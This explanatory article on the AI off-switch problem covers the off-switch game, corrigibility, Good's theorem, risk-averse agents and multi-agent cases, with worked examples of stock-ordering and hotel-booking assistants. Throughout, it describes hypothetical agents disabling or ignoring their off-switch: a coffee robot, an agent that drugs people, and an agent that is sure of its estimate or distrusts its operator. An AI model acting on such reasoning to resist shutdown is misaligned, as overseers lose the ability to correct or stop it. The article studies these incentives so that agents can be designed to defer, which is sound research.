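# Why an AI that expects to do better later may resist its off-switch

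## The off-switch problem and the model used to study it

The off-switch problem, or shutdown problem, is how to design an AI system that does useful work and still lets people turn it off when they want to. The problem barely arises for simple programs. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has no information about its own shutdown and cannot prevent it, so whether it stops depends only on the people running it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) contrasts MuZero with an agent that has a goal, can foresee its shutdown and can interfere with its switch, so that whether it stops depends partly on its goal.

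Suppose a small firm gives an AI assistant the job of ordering its stock. On the first day, the assistant misreads two suppliers' catalogues and the firm loses money. The operator, the person who controls the off-switch, tells the assistant to shut down. By then the assistant has found its mistake. It estimates that finishing today's orders will lose the firm another 10 units of value, but that its work from tomorrow on will bring in 50. Staying on is therefore worth 40, while shutting down is worth 0. If the assistant always chooses the option with the highest expected value and can ignore the instruction, ignoring it seems to be the better option.

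This can happen even if the assistant's only aim is to serve the operator's interests. But the sum leaves out the operator's decision to switch the assistant off (the press), and she may have had a reason for it. If the press is evidence that the 50 is far too high, the assistant should lower the figure and shut down. If the press shows only that today went badly, which the assistant already knew, it has no reason to change the 50. When does an agent that maximises expected utility have a reason to accept shutdown, and when does it have a reason to resist?

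### Expected utility and evidence

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so it relies on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possibility. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the idea from the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave it an axiomatic basis in the 1940s. On their account, any agent with sufficiently consistent preferences (for example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) behaves as though it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. None of this requires feelings or consciousness. Readers who dislike saying that a machine "wants" or "knows" things can follow Thornley and read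 these words as "acts as if it wants" and "acts as if it knows".

Suppose the assistant proposes to send a single order. It believes there is a 60% chance that the order helps the firm, worth +10, and a 40% chance that the order does harm, worth −10. The expected utility of sending it is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

Now the operator looks at each order first and can press the button to stop it. She is a decent judge but sometimes gets it wrong. Out of 100 such orders, 60 are good and she stops 10 of them by mistake; 40 are bad and she stops 30. The 40 orders she stops have an average utility of (10 × 10 − 30 × 10) / 40 = −5. The 60 she lets through average (50 × 10 − 10 × 10) / 60, or about 6.7. These are conditional expectations, which are averages taken only over the cases in which a particular event has happened. In symbols, E[U | press] = −5 and E[U | no press] ≈ 6.7, where U is the utility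 of the order and the bar means "given". The assistant's estimate is 2 before the operator decides and should fall to −5 if she presses the button.

A power cut that stopped 40 orders in every 100 at random would catch 24 good ones and 16 bad ones. Their average utility would be 2, the same as the assistant's estimate beforehand, so the assistant would learn nothing about an order from the power cut. It does learn something from the operator's press, because she is much more likely to stop a bad order (three times in four) than a good one (one time in six). A press is informative when its probability depends on the order's utility in this way.

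### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to stay on

The older argument about off-switches concerns agents that learn nothing about what to aim at when someone presses the switch. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) makes the argument with a chess robot. He points out that a robot that has lost power plays no more chess, so a robot whose utility function counts chess games gives shutdown a very low value and will act to prevent it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes staying on as an instrumental subgoal, which an agent pursues because it helps with nearly any goal, without anyone having programmed it in.

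In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagined a robot whose sole instruction is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee once it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off-switch. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.9. If it disables the switch first, its expected reward is 1, minus any reward lost by disabling it. The robot therefore disables the switch whenever that loss is less than 0.1.

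Critics have disputed how much follows from this. In a 2019 public exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described a toy decision problem in which a robot's only reward comes from coffee, a human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing that button, however small the risk of shutdown, and Russell called this a simple mathematical observation. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied that the robot loses this motive once the coffee arrives, and that no competent designer would leave safeguards out of the objective. The neuroscientist Tony Zador added that attacking people is risky for a robot because they may retaliate.

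Zador's point amounts to making it less worthwhile to disable the switch, and LeCun's first point limits how long the motive lasts. Both are fair, but the AI still has a reason to stay on while it has work left to do, and an assistant that orders stock always does. The appeal to safeguards is harder to settle. Russell replied that companies put wrong objectives into powerful systems all the time, and gave Facebook's past use of click rates as an example. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already raised a different difficulty in *Corrigibility*: a penalty for blocking the off-switch leaves the underlying motive in place, so a capable agent has reason to look for ways of staying on that the penalty doesn't cover. This does not prove that every safeguard must fail, but it does suggest removing the motive, if possible, before relying on safeguards against it.

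### Two kinds of agent

The chess robot and the coffee robot both have a fixed reward function, so a human who reaches for the switch is an obstacle to their goal. One can instead build an agent that tries to maximise the operator's utility but is unsure what that utility is. For such an agent, the operator's behaviour, including pressing the switch, is evidence about what it is trying to maximise. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly limits the argument for resisting human override to cases where the agent treats its goal as settled and the intervention as interference with no corrective value.

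The formal version of this second design is an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it under the name in the paper's title, and the shorter name came later. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out a person's reward function from her behaviour. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but it should not want coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot has one permanent objective, the human's reward, and it gets better at pursuing that objective as it learns.

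The game has two players, a human and a robot, who act in a shared world. At each step both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. The human observes θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over θ and updates that distribution as it watches the human act.

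In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, in any mix, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If its average estimate of θ is 0.6, the paperclips have an expected value of 54, the mixed batch 50 and the staples 36, so it makes paperclips.

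The robot's degree of uncertainty makes no difference to that last step. It makes paperclips if it is nearly certain that θ is 0.6, and also if it thinks 0.2 and 1 are equally likely. As Russell notes, an agent that can learn nothing more about its objective may as well average over the possibilities and treat the average as fixed. Uncertainty starts to matter when the agent can still get evidence. If the robot that thinks 0.2 and 1 are equally likely could find out θ before choosing, it would make staples worth 72 if θ were 0.2 and paperclips worth 90 if θ were 1, an average of 81 instead of 54. The nearly certain robot would gain almost nothing from finding out. An agent's reason to listen to its operator therefore depends on both how much it has left to learn and whether it can learn from her behaviour.

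For years researchers solved assistance games only in very small settings, with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in an environment based on the video game Minecraft. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and the assistant could not see the plan. Paired with a simulated builder, it completed about 27% of the structure itself and cut the builder's own actions from about 200 to 158. In one example with a human, the assistant built the walls too high. When the human broke a single block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. According to the theory, an assistant should also treat an attempt to switch it off as information, but this study did not include an off-switch.

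### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision by an agent and one reply by its operator. The agent is considering one action, such as sending the order, which has utility U for the operator. She knows U, while the agent has only a belief about it. The agent moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the operator, for instance by disabling the switch. It can defer, which means telling her what it proposes to do, leaving the switch working and accepting her decision. Or it can switch itself off. The operator gets a turn only if the agent defers, and then she either presses the switch or lets the action go ahead. Shutdown has utility 0 by convention.

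| Agent's move | Operator would press | Operator would not press |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the payoff in the table, so their interests do not conflict, but they have different information. In the model, the operator cannot write down her utility function in full, so the agent is unsure of it, but she can judge the particular action in front of her, at least approximately.

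In the earlier example of 100 orders, acting at once yields an average of 2 and switching off yields 0. Deferring yields an average of (50 × 10 − 10 × 10) / 100 = 4, because the operator prevents more harm than her mistakes cause. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring is never worse than the alternatives if the operator makes no mistakes.

The model is simple because it makes some strong assumptions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lists several, including that the operator knows everything the agent knows, that asking her carries no penalty, and that the game lasts for one round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted another, that the press is the agent's only source of information about U. With other sources, the agent might prefer to disable the switch, learn what it can, and decide afterwards. For the ordering assistant,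 the single-round assumption matters most, because the table includes the value of today's order but not the 50 units the assistant expects from tomorrow on, and adding them can reverse its choice.

### Corrigibility

The broader property that designers want is called corrigibility. Soares and colleagues, who introduced the term in this literature, call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". It must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair a broken safety measure, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

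Since that is a lot to formalise at once, they singled out the shutdown button as a test case and asked for a utility function that meets five conditions:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
- It builds subsystems and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
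- In all other respects it pursues its ordinary goal.

The third condition matters because an agent that finds shutdown too attractive might misbehave on purpose so that its operator presses the button. Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all five conditions. Nayebi (2026) restates the list as the definition of corrigibility. Thornley's narrower term, "shutdownable", means only that an agent shuts down when people want it to.

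Corrigibility describes an agent's behaviour, whatever produces it. In the off-switch game, an agent defers because deferring has the highest expected utility, and it would stop if another action had higher expected utility. Before the game was published, Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about utility would be enough to make an agent corrigible. They imagined programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them, expecting that they can always voice their displeasure if it does something alarming. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Although it is unsure which drug produces more satisfaction, it is certain that satisfaction is the right thing to maximise, so pressing the off-switch would not make it doubt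 that goal.

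## When it pays an agent to leave its off-switch working

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote a formula for how much an agent gains by deferring to its operator rather than acting at once or switching itself off. The formula shows when the agent should welcome the operator's decision and when it should try to avoid it.

### The incentive to defer

Let p(U) be the probability that the operator allows an action whose utility is U. If the agent defers, it gets U when she allows the action and 0 when she presses the switch, so an action of utility U brings it p(U) × U on average. The agent doesn't know U, so it averages again over its belief, which gives E[p(U)U]. If it doesn't defer, the best it can do is act when E[U] is positive and switch itself off when E[U] is negative. That is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to defer, written Δ, is the difference:

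Δ = E[p(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

In the earlier example of 100 stock orders, deferring is worth 4 and acting at once is worth 2, so Δ is 2.

A little rearranging makes the formula easier to interpret. Deferring differs from acting at once only in the cases where the operator presses, because the agent then gets 0 instead of U. Its advantage over acting is therefore −P(press) × E[U | press]. Deferring differs from switching off only in the cases where she doesn't press, so its advantage over switching off is P(no press) × E[U | no press]. Since Δ compares deferring with the better alternative, it equals whichever advantage is smaller:

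Δ = min{ −P(press) × E[U | press], P(no press) × E[U | no press] }

For the stock orders, the advantage over acting is 0.4 × 5 = 2 and the advantage over switching off is 0.6 × 6.7 = 4, so Δ is again 2.

An agent strictly prefers to defer exactly when it expects the actions its operator stops to be bad on average and the actions she allows to be good on average. Both averages come from the agent's own beliefs, so if it has a low enough opinion of her judgement, it has no incentive to defer, even if she is an excellent operator.

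### An operator who makes no mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an operator rational if she allows every action with a utility of 0 or more and stops every action with a utility below 0. With such an operator, neither advantage in the formula can be negative, so Δ cannot be negative either. If the agent thinks that U could be either positive or negative, both advantages are above zero and deferring is strictly the best choice. This is Theorem 1 of "The Off-Switch Game".

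The result also holds without averaging over U. If the operator is rational, an agent that defers gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. So whatever U turns out to be, it does at least as well as an agent that acts at once or one that switches itself off.

The theorem requires the agent to be unsure of U, but the reason for its doubt doesn't matter. The agent may not know what the operator wants, or it may know exactly what she wants but lack a fact that she has, such as that a supplier went bankrupt this morning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the second possibility to explain why even an agent that knew its operator's utility function would need an off-switch.

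If an agent is certain that an order is worth 10, it expects a rational operator to allow the order, so deferring and acting are equally good. But if the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the operator will press the switch anyway, deferring lowers the expected value by 0.1, so it prefers to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is optimal for an agent that has no doubt only if the operator is rational. For Russell's coffee robot, which has a 10% chance of being switched off, Δ is −0.1.

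Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove the result again in a model closer to how AI systems learn what people prefer. The operator first compares pairs of options, and the agent estimates her utility function from her answers. The agent then proposes a new act to replace the status quo, and it can carry out the act, drop it, or let her decide. If she is rational, she picks whichever of the two has the higher utility, so letting her decide is always at least as good as the alternatives. Being rational in this model also requires her to be able to compare any two options. Benavoli and colleagues show that if she has to choose between options she can't compare, she may answer differently at different times, and the agent will mistake the inconsistency for error.

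An AI can have an incentive to defer even without built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI that repeatedly chooses between acting on its own and asking for oversight. The AI permits oversight because of the rewards it has learned to expect from asking, so the size of the incentive depends on how the designer sets those rewards. The off-switch game is the special case with one decision, in which the overseer can only allow the action or switch the AI off.

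### Booking a hotel

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from a 2019 book by Russell. Alice's AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book her into an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. The average is 10, so if Rob has to choose between booking and doing nothing, it books.

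Suppose Rob can ask Alice first. The booking has a 60% chance of a positive value, averaging 30, and Alice then approves it. It has a 40% chance of a negative value, and she then refuses and gets 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, compared with 10 for booking at once. The incentive to defer is the difference, 8, which equals the 40% chance of a bad booking multiplied by the average loss of 20 that Alice's refusal prevents.

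Neth also gives Rob a more confident belief, in which the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90. Rob is now 90% sure that Alice would want the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the incentive to ask has dropped from 8 to 0.5. A bad booking is now a quarter as likely and its average loss is a quarter as large, so the incentive is one sixteenth of what it was.

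Theorem 1 guarantees the sign of the incentive but not its size. If interrupting Alice lowers her utility by 1 unit, the confident Rob, who gains only 0.5 by asking, should go ahead without her. The less confident Rob should still ask.

The size of the agent's incentive to defer depends on its best guess about U and how uncertain it is about that guess. If its belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, and its operator is rational, the incentive is about 0.8. Doubling the standard deviation raises the incentive to about 4, while doubling the mean instead lowers it to less than 0.1. So an agent has least reason to leave its off-switch working when it is optimistic about its plan and sure of its estimate.

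Designers can make an agent defer more readily by making it more uncertain, but it then makes worse choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured this tradeoff in a version of the game where each customer gives the agent a rough indication of how much she would value an action. They made the agent more uncertain by programming it to treat these indications as less reliable than they are. The average value it produced was highest when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced this value more when the agent had more actions to choose from. In the extreme case, an agent that knows nothing about what its operator wants can't pick out an action worth proposing to her.

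### A press that carries no information

Now suppose that the operator, or whatever controls the power, allows an action with a fixed probability q that doesn't depend on U. The value of deferring is then E[qU] = q × E[U]. If E[U] is positive, the agent would get all of E[U] by acting at once, so deferring gives up (1 − q) × E[U]. If E[U] is negative, the agent can avoid the expected loss by switching itself off. Deferring can tie with the best alternative, for instance when E[U] is 0, or when q is 1 and E[U] is positive, but it is never strictly better.

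The rearranged formula gives the same result. Δ is positive only if the actions stopped are bad on average and the actions allowed are good on average, which means E[U | press] is negative and E[U | no press] is positive. If the press is independent of U, both equal E[U], so Δ can't be positive.

If the agent sends every stock order at once, the average result is worth 2. Deferring to the operator raises this to 4, a gain of 2. If the agent instead leaves itself exposed to a power cut that stops as many orders as the operator would, but at random, the average falls to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, a loss of 0.8.

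An uninformative press gives an agent no reason to comply, because it doesn't change the agent's estimate of U. If going ahead looked worthwhile before the press, it still does, and the press only takes away the chance to do it. If going ahead already looked harmful, the agent would have stopped without the press.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use lightning as their example of a random shutdown. Protecting a machine against lightning is sensible, and the firm in the example would probably be pleased if its assistant arranged a backup battery. The danger arises when an agent also treats its operator's presses of the off-switch as random events. Its calculation is then the same as for the power cut, however carefully she decides when to press.

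*The Veto Variable* points out that such an agent has an incentive to reduce the chance of an override only if it can gain more than it loses by doing so. Otherwise, it would be better off without the override but has no incentive to act against it. The assistant facing random power cuts would give up as much as 0.8 units per order to be rid of them.

A press can also give the agent some information without changing its choice. The agent will prefer stopping to going ahead only if the press brings its estimate of U below zero, and a press from an error-prone operator may not lower it that far.

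### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of the theorem in 1967, in response to a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should use a probability based on everything they know about the race rather than one based only on who the rider is, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments to a note Frank Ramsey left unpublished, to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931, and to Leonard Savage in 1954.

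Good considered an agent that has several acts to choose from and can make a free observation before choosing. Let e stand for a possible result of the observation. If the agent observes first, it can pick the best act for each result, and its expected utility is

Σ P(e) × max over acts of E[utility of act | e]

If it chooses straight away, it has to pick a single act to cover every result:

max over acts of Σ P(e) × E[utility of act | e]

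An agent that observes before it acts can still choose the act it would have chosen without observing, so it can't expect to do worse. It expects to do strictly better unless the same act is best whatever it observes.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates Good's theorem with a race between two horses that seem equally likely to win. A bet on either pays $1 if the horse wins and loses $2 if it doesn't, so its expected value is −$0.50 and the best choice is not to bet. A weather forecast would show which horse has a three-quarters chance of winning, and a bet on that horse has an expected value of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = $0.25. That bet will still lose one time in four. Free evidence can mislead, but by Good's theorem an agent can't expect to do worse by looking at it.

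The hotel example has the same structure. If Rob hears Alice's answer and then picks the better option, it books the hotel after a yes, which is worth 30 on average, and does nothing after a no. Its expected utility is 18, the same as when it defers.

The theorem assumes that the observation is free and does not change the available acts or their utilities. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, which would violate the second assumption. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that the guarantee fails in games where an agent's actions change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, so additional information can lower the agent's expected utility.

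### Why deferring differs from learning

The assistant loses 0.8 by leaving itself exposed to random shutdowns because a power cut forces it to stop. Learning that the power has failed does it no harm, so the loss is consistent with Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility.

Neth points out that when Rob defers to Alice, it learns her answer but also gives up the choice of how to respond. If she refuses the hotel, Rob can't book it anyway. Good's theorem covers only the learning, because it assumes that the agent keeps all its options.

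The difference shows up if we add a third possibility, in which Rob asks Alice and then decides for itself. In the figures below, Rob believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60. In the bottom row, Alice says yes 60% of the time, regardless of what she wants.

| Alice's answer | Book at once | Ask and obey | Ask and then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Random | 10 | 6 | 10 |

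When Alice is always correct, Rob would do as she says anyway, so it loses nothing by handing over the decision. When her answer is random, Rob loses nothing by hearing it but loses 4 if it has to obey. Neth shows that having to obey can be worse for Rob than only hearing the answer even when Alice is usually right and only occasionally misleads it.

An agent that values information has a reason to keep watching its off-switch, but not necessarily to keep the switch connected to the power supply. It might prefer that a press only send it a message, so that it can update its estimate and then decide for itself whether to shut down. That preference would be fully consistent with Good's theorem, but the agent would not be under anyone's control.

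Philosophers have a stricter idea of deference that would close the gap. *Deference done better* proposes that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of one's own. An agent that deferred to its operator in this way would be content to let her opinions settle any choice it faced. The agent in the off-switch game is much less deferential, because it hands over a decision only when it expects to gain from it.

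### Why an agent might avoid information

Neth also questions whether an AI agent would always value learning. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and either assumption might be false.

Some decision rules give extra weight to bad outcomes. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) explains a rule developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. An agent following it values an act by starting with the act's worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted according to the probability of getting at least that much. Expected utility theory uses the probability itself as the weight, while a risk-avoiding agent uses something smaller, such as the probability squared.

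Suppose such an agent holds one of 100 lottery tickets, doesn't know which, and values every dollar equally. The safe lottery pays $1,000 on every ticket. The risky lottery pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. The agent values the risky lottery at 0.99² × $1,000 + 0.1² × $1,000, or about $990, so it prefers the safe one.

Suppose somebody offers to tell the agent, for free, whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the agent will value the risky lottery at (10/11)² × 2,000, or about $1,653, and switch to it. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000. Accepting the information amounts to choosing the risky lottery, which the agent currently thinks is worse, so it declines. An agent that maximises expected money would not mind finding out, because it would have chosen the risky lottery from the start for its average payout of $1,090.

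In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak attributes such cases to the risk of misleading evidence. Almost any evidence that could improve a decision could also make it worse. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the likely improvement always outweighs this risk, but for a more cautious agent it may not. Neth adds that agents can also prefer not to learn when they use ranges of probabilities because they lack the evidence for exact figures. Designers might want AI agents to have either feature, since many people are cautious in these ways.

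Doubt about one's own reasoning can have the same effect on an agent that does maximise expected utility. In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased. She can stay out, make a modest bet that wins or loses $1, or make a very risky bet that wins $2 or loses $10. If she sees the first toss and reasons correctly, she will give the same side a two-thirds chance of coming up again and make the modest bet, which is worth $0.33. But she suspects that she might read too much into a single toss and make the very risky bet, which she now values at −$2. If she thinks the chance of this is above one in seven, she expects to do better by not looking, even if she would in fact have reasoned correctly.

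An AI agent could have good grounds for the same suspicion. Updating exactly by the rules of probability is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent would at best approximate it, and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would realise this about itself. If an agent has any such doubt, however small, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information.

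These arguments do little to weaken Theorem 1. If the operator is rational and the switch works automatically, a deferring agent gets the larger of U and 0 in every case. Even a very cautious agent has no reason to turn that down, and mistakes in its updating don't change this result, because the switch works whatever the agent concludes. An agent that distrusts its own reasoning might prefer an automatic switch to one that lets the agent make the final decision.

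The doubts matter more when the agent hears the answer and then has to act on it. Suppose Rob thinks it might do the opposite of what Alice's answer calls for, rejecting good hotels and booking bad ones. Doing the opposite is worth −8 on average, compared with 18 for acting correctly. Rob should then book without asking if it puts the chance of this mistake above 31%.

Caution matters when the operator can make mistakes, but it doesn't always make an agent more likely to resist. In the example of the 100 stock orders, an assistant might be so cautious that it cubes the probabilities instead of squaring them. It would then value sending an order at once at about −5.7 and deferring to the operator at about −1.5, because she lets some bad orders through. Since both values are negative, it would switch itself off rather than do either.

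## How a button press can stop telling the agent anything

Lightning gives the agent no information about U because it is equally likely to strike whether the agent's action is good or bad. An operator's press usually depends on U, but it can still fail to change the agent's choice. This can happen in a single decision, even when the agent reasons correctly and knows how often its operator makes mistakes.

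### An agent that is already sure

Suppose the agent is certain of U, and let p be the probability that the operator allows the action. If U is positive, acting at once is worth U and deferring is worth pU, so

Δ = pU − U = −(1 − p)U

If U is negative, the agent's best alternative is to switch itself off, which is worth 0, so

Δ = pU − 0 = pU

Neither figure can be above zero. The first is zero only if the operator is certain to allow the action, and the second only if she is certain to stop it. An agent that is sure of U is therefore willing to defer only if it believes she will make no mistake, and even then it is indifferent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but the equation in their proof swaps the two cases. As printed, it implies that an agent that is sure of U has an incentive to defer to almost any operator.

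Evidence changes a belief by moving probability from some possibilities to others. An agent that is certain of U has already put all its probability on one value, so a button press can't change its estimate. If it is certain that U is 10, then E[U | press] is also 10, and the agent can only explain the press as a mistake by the operator, even though she may have had an excellent reason for it.

Sometimes the agent would be right to disregard the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off-switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. But an agent that was just as sure and wrong about what to do would make the same calculation and also disregard the button.

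An agent can stop learning anything from a button press because of how it learns what the operator wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study an agent that estimates the operator's utility function from her past choices, such as which of two risottos she prefers. They prove that if she makes random errors, an agent with no uncertainty about her utility never defers to her. This holds even if the agent's estimate is wrong, as long as it is a single figure.

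Many machine-learning methods produce only a single best estimate. In 1,000 simulated games, Benavoli and colleagues gave the agent 30 error-prone comparisons and tried four ways of estimating the operator's utility. The agent never deferred when it kept only its best estimate, as a standard neural network would. It sometimes deferred with the other three methods, which also tracked how uncertain the estimate was. Those three methods differ in accuracy, but the agent made nearly the same decisions with each, so a rough measure of uncertainty worked nearly as well as an exact one.

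They also considered what happens if consulting the operator reduces the agent's payoff, even slightly. An agent that is sure of the operator's utility then never defers, even if the operator is perfectly rational, because deferring would only be as good as deciding alone without that reduction.

### An operator who makes mistakes

An agent that has some doubt about U can gain by deferring to an operator who makes mistakes, provided that she doesn't make too many. In the model used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the probability that she allows an action is

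p(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she never makes a mistake, and as β grows her decisions approach coin tosses. She makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. With β = 5, she wrongly stops an order worth 5 about 27% of the time, an order worth 10 about 12% of the time, and an order worth 50 about one time in 22,000.

If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to defer is

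Δ = σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

A correction is any operator decision that goes against the agent's best guess. If μ is positive, the agent would otherwise act, so the operator corrects it by pressing the button. If μ is negative, the agent would otherwise switch itself off, so the operator corrects it by letting the action go ahead. The slope of p(U), written p′(U), is how fast the operator's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's utility.

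The formula follows from the identity E[U × p(U)] = μE[p(U)] + σ²E[p′(U)], which holds when U is normally distributed. The left side is the value of deferring. If μ is positive, the agent could get μ by acting at once, and subtracting that leaves σ²E[p′(U)] − μ(1 − E[p(U)]), where 1 − E[p(U)] is the chance of a press. If μ is negative, the agent's best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, so the gain from deferring is σ²E[p′(U)] + μE[p(U)], where the second term is negative.

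The first term of the formula is what the agent gains because the operator's corrections depend on U. The second is what it would lose if they came at random. The gain is large if the agent is very unsure of U and the operator's decisions respond sharply to it. If she were on average no more likely to allow a better action than a worse one, the first term would be zero or negative, and the agent would have no positive incentive to defer.

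Suppose the assistant believes that an order is worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows its incentive to defer to four different operators.

| β | Chance that she stops an order worth 10 | Gain from her judgement | Loss if presses were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.42 | 1.59 | 0.83 |
| 2.5 | 2% | 2.40 | 1.81 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 12% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 27% | 1.78 | 3.03 | −1.25 |

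A worse operator reduces Δ in two ways. She presses more often, and her presses depend less on what the order is worth.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact point at which the agent changes its mind. In the same model, it defers if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

For the assistant, σ²/(2β) is 50/β, which is at least 10 when β is at most 5. In the table's row for β = 5, the gain and the loss are equal.

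Because σ is squared, confidence has a strong effect. If the assistant halves its standard deviation to 5 and still expects the order to be worth 10, it will defer only to an operator whose β is at most 1.25. Such an operator would wrongly stop an order worth 10 about once in 3,000 times. The assistant now needs a far better operator to make asking worthwhile because it has gathered more evidence, as its designers presumably wanted, not because it has become hostile to oversight. Only an agent with μ = 0, which has no preference between acting and switching off, will defer however large β is.

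Other agents' actions can also push an agent near the threshold across it. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control an advertising campaign under one marketing manager with β = 1. Each agent believes its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0.5, so if the other campaign were cancelled, either agent would wait for the manager's decision, which it values at 0.49, rather than launch immediately for 0.48.

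When both campaigns are possible, they share one budget. An agent that waits gives the manager the chance to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. If the other agent launches, the first agent expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from launching too. The only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch without asking. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values, but small departures from that rule are enough to bring the problem back.

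### Which mistakes matter

The normal distribution and the formula for p(U) are convenient, but there is no particular reason why real beliefs and real mistakes should fit them. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that the agent's decision depends on just five quantities, whatever shape its belief has. They are the probability that the action is good, its average utility if it is good, its average utility if it is bad, and the operator's chance of deciding correctly in each of those two cases. The agent prefers acting at once to deferring if

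P(good) × P(error | good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(correct | bad) × average loss

The left side is the value that the operator would destroy by stopping good actions, and the right side is the harm that she would prevent by stopping bad ones. (Wängberg and colleagues print this condition with a mistake in the first term, which would make it impossible to satisfy. The version here follows from the payoffs in their proof.)

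In the earlier example of 100 stock orders, each worth either +10 or −10, the left side is 0.6 × 1/6 × 10 = 1 and the right side is 0.4 × 3/4 × 10 = 3, so the assistant defers. If she still stopped three quarters of the bad orders, asking her would be worthwhile as long as she wrongly stopped fewer than half of the good ones.

Now suppose each good order is worth 40 instead of 10. The operator still makes the right decision 80 times out of 100, but the left side rises to 4, and the assistant does better by sending every order without asking. Her error rate alone doesn't determine whether the agent should listen to her. A few mistaken presses can outweigh many correct ones if the agent believes good actions help much more than bad ones hurt.

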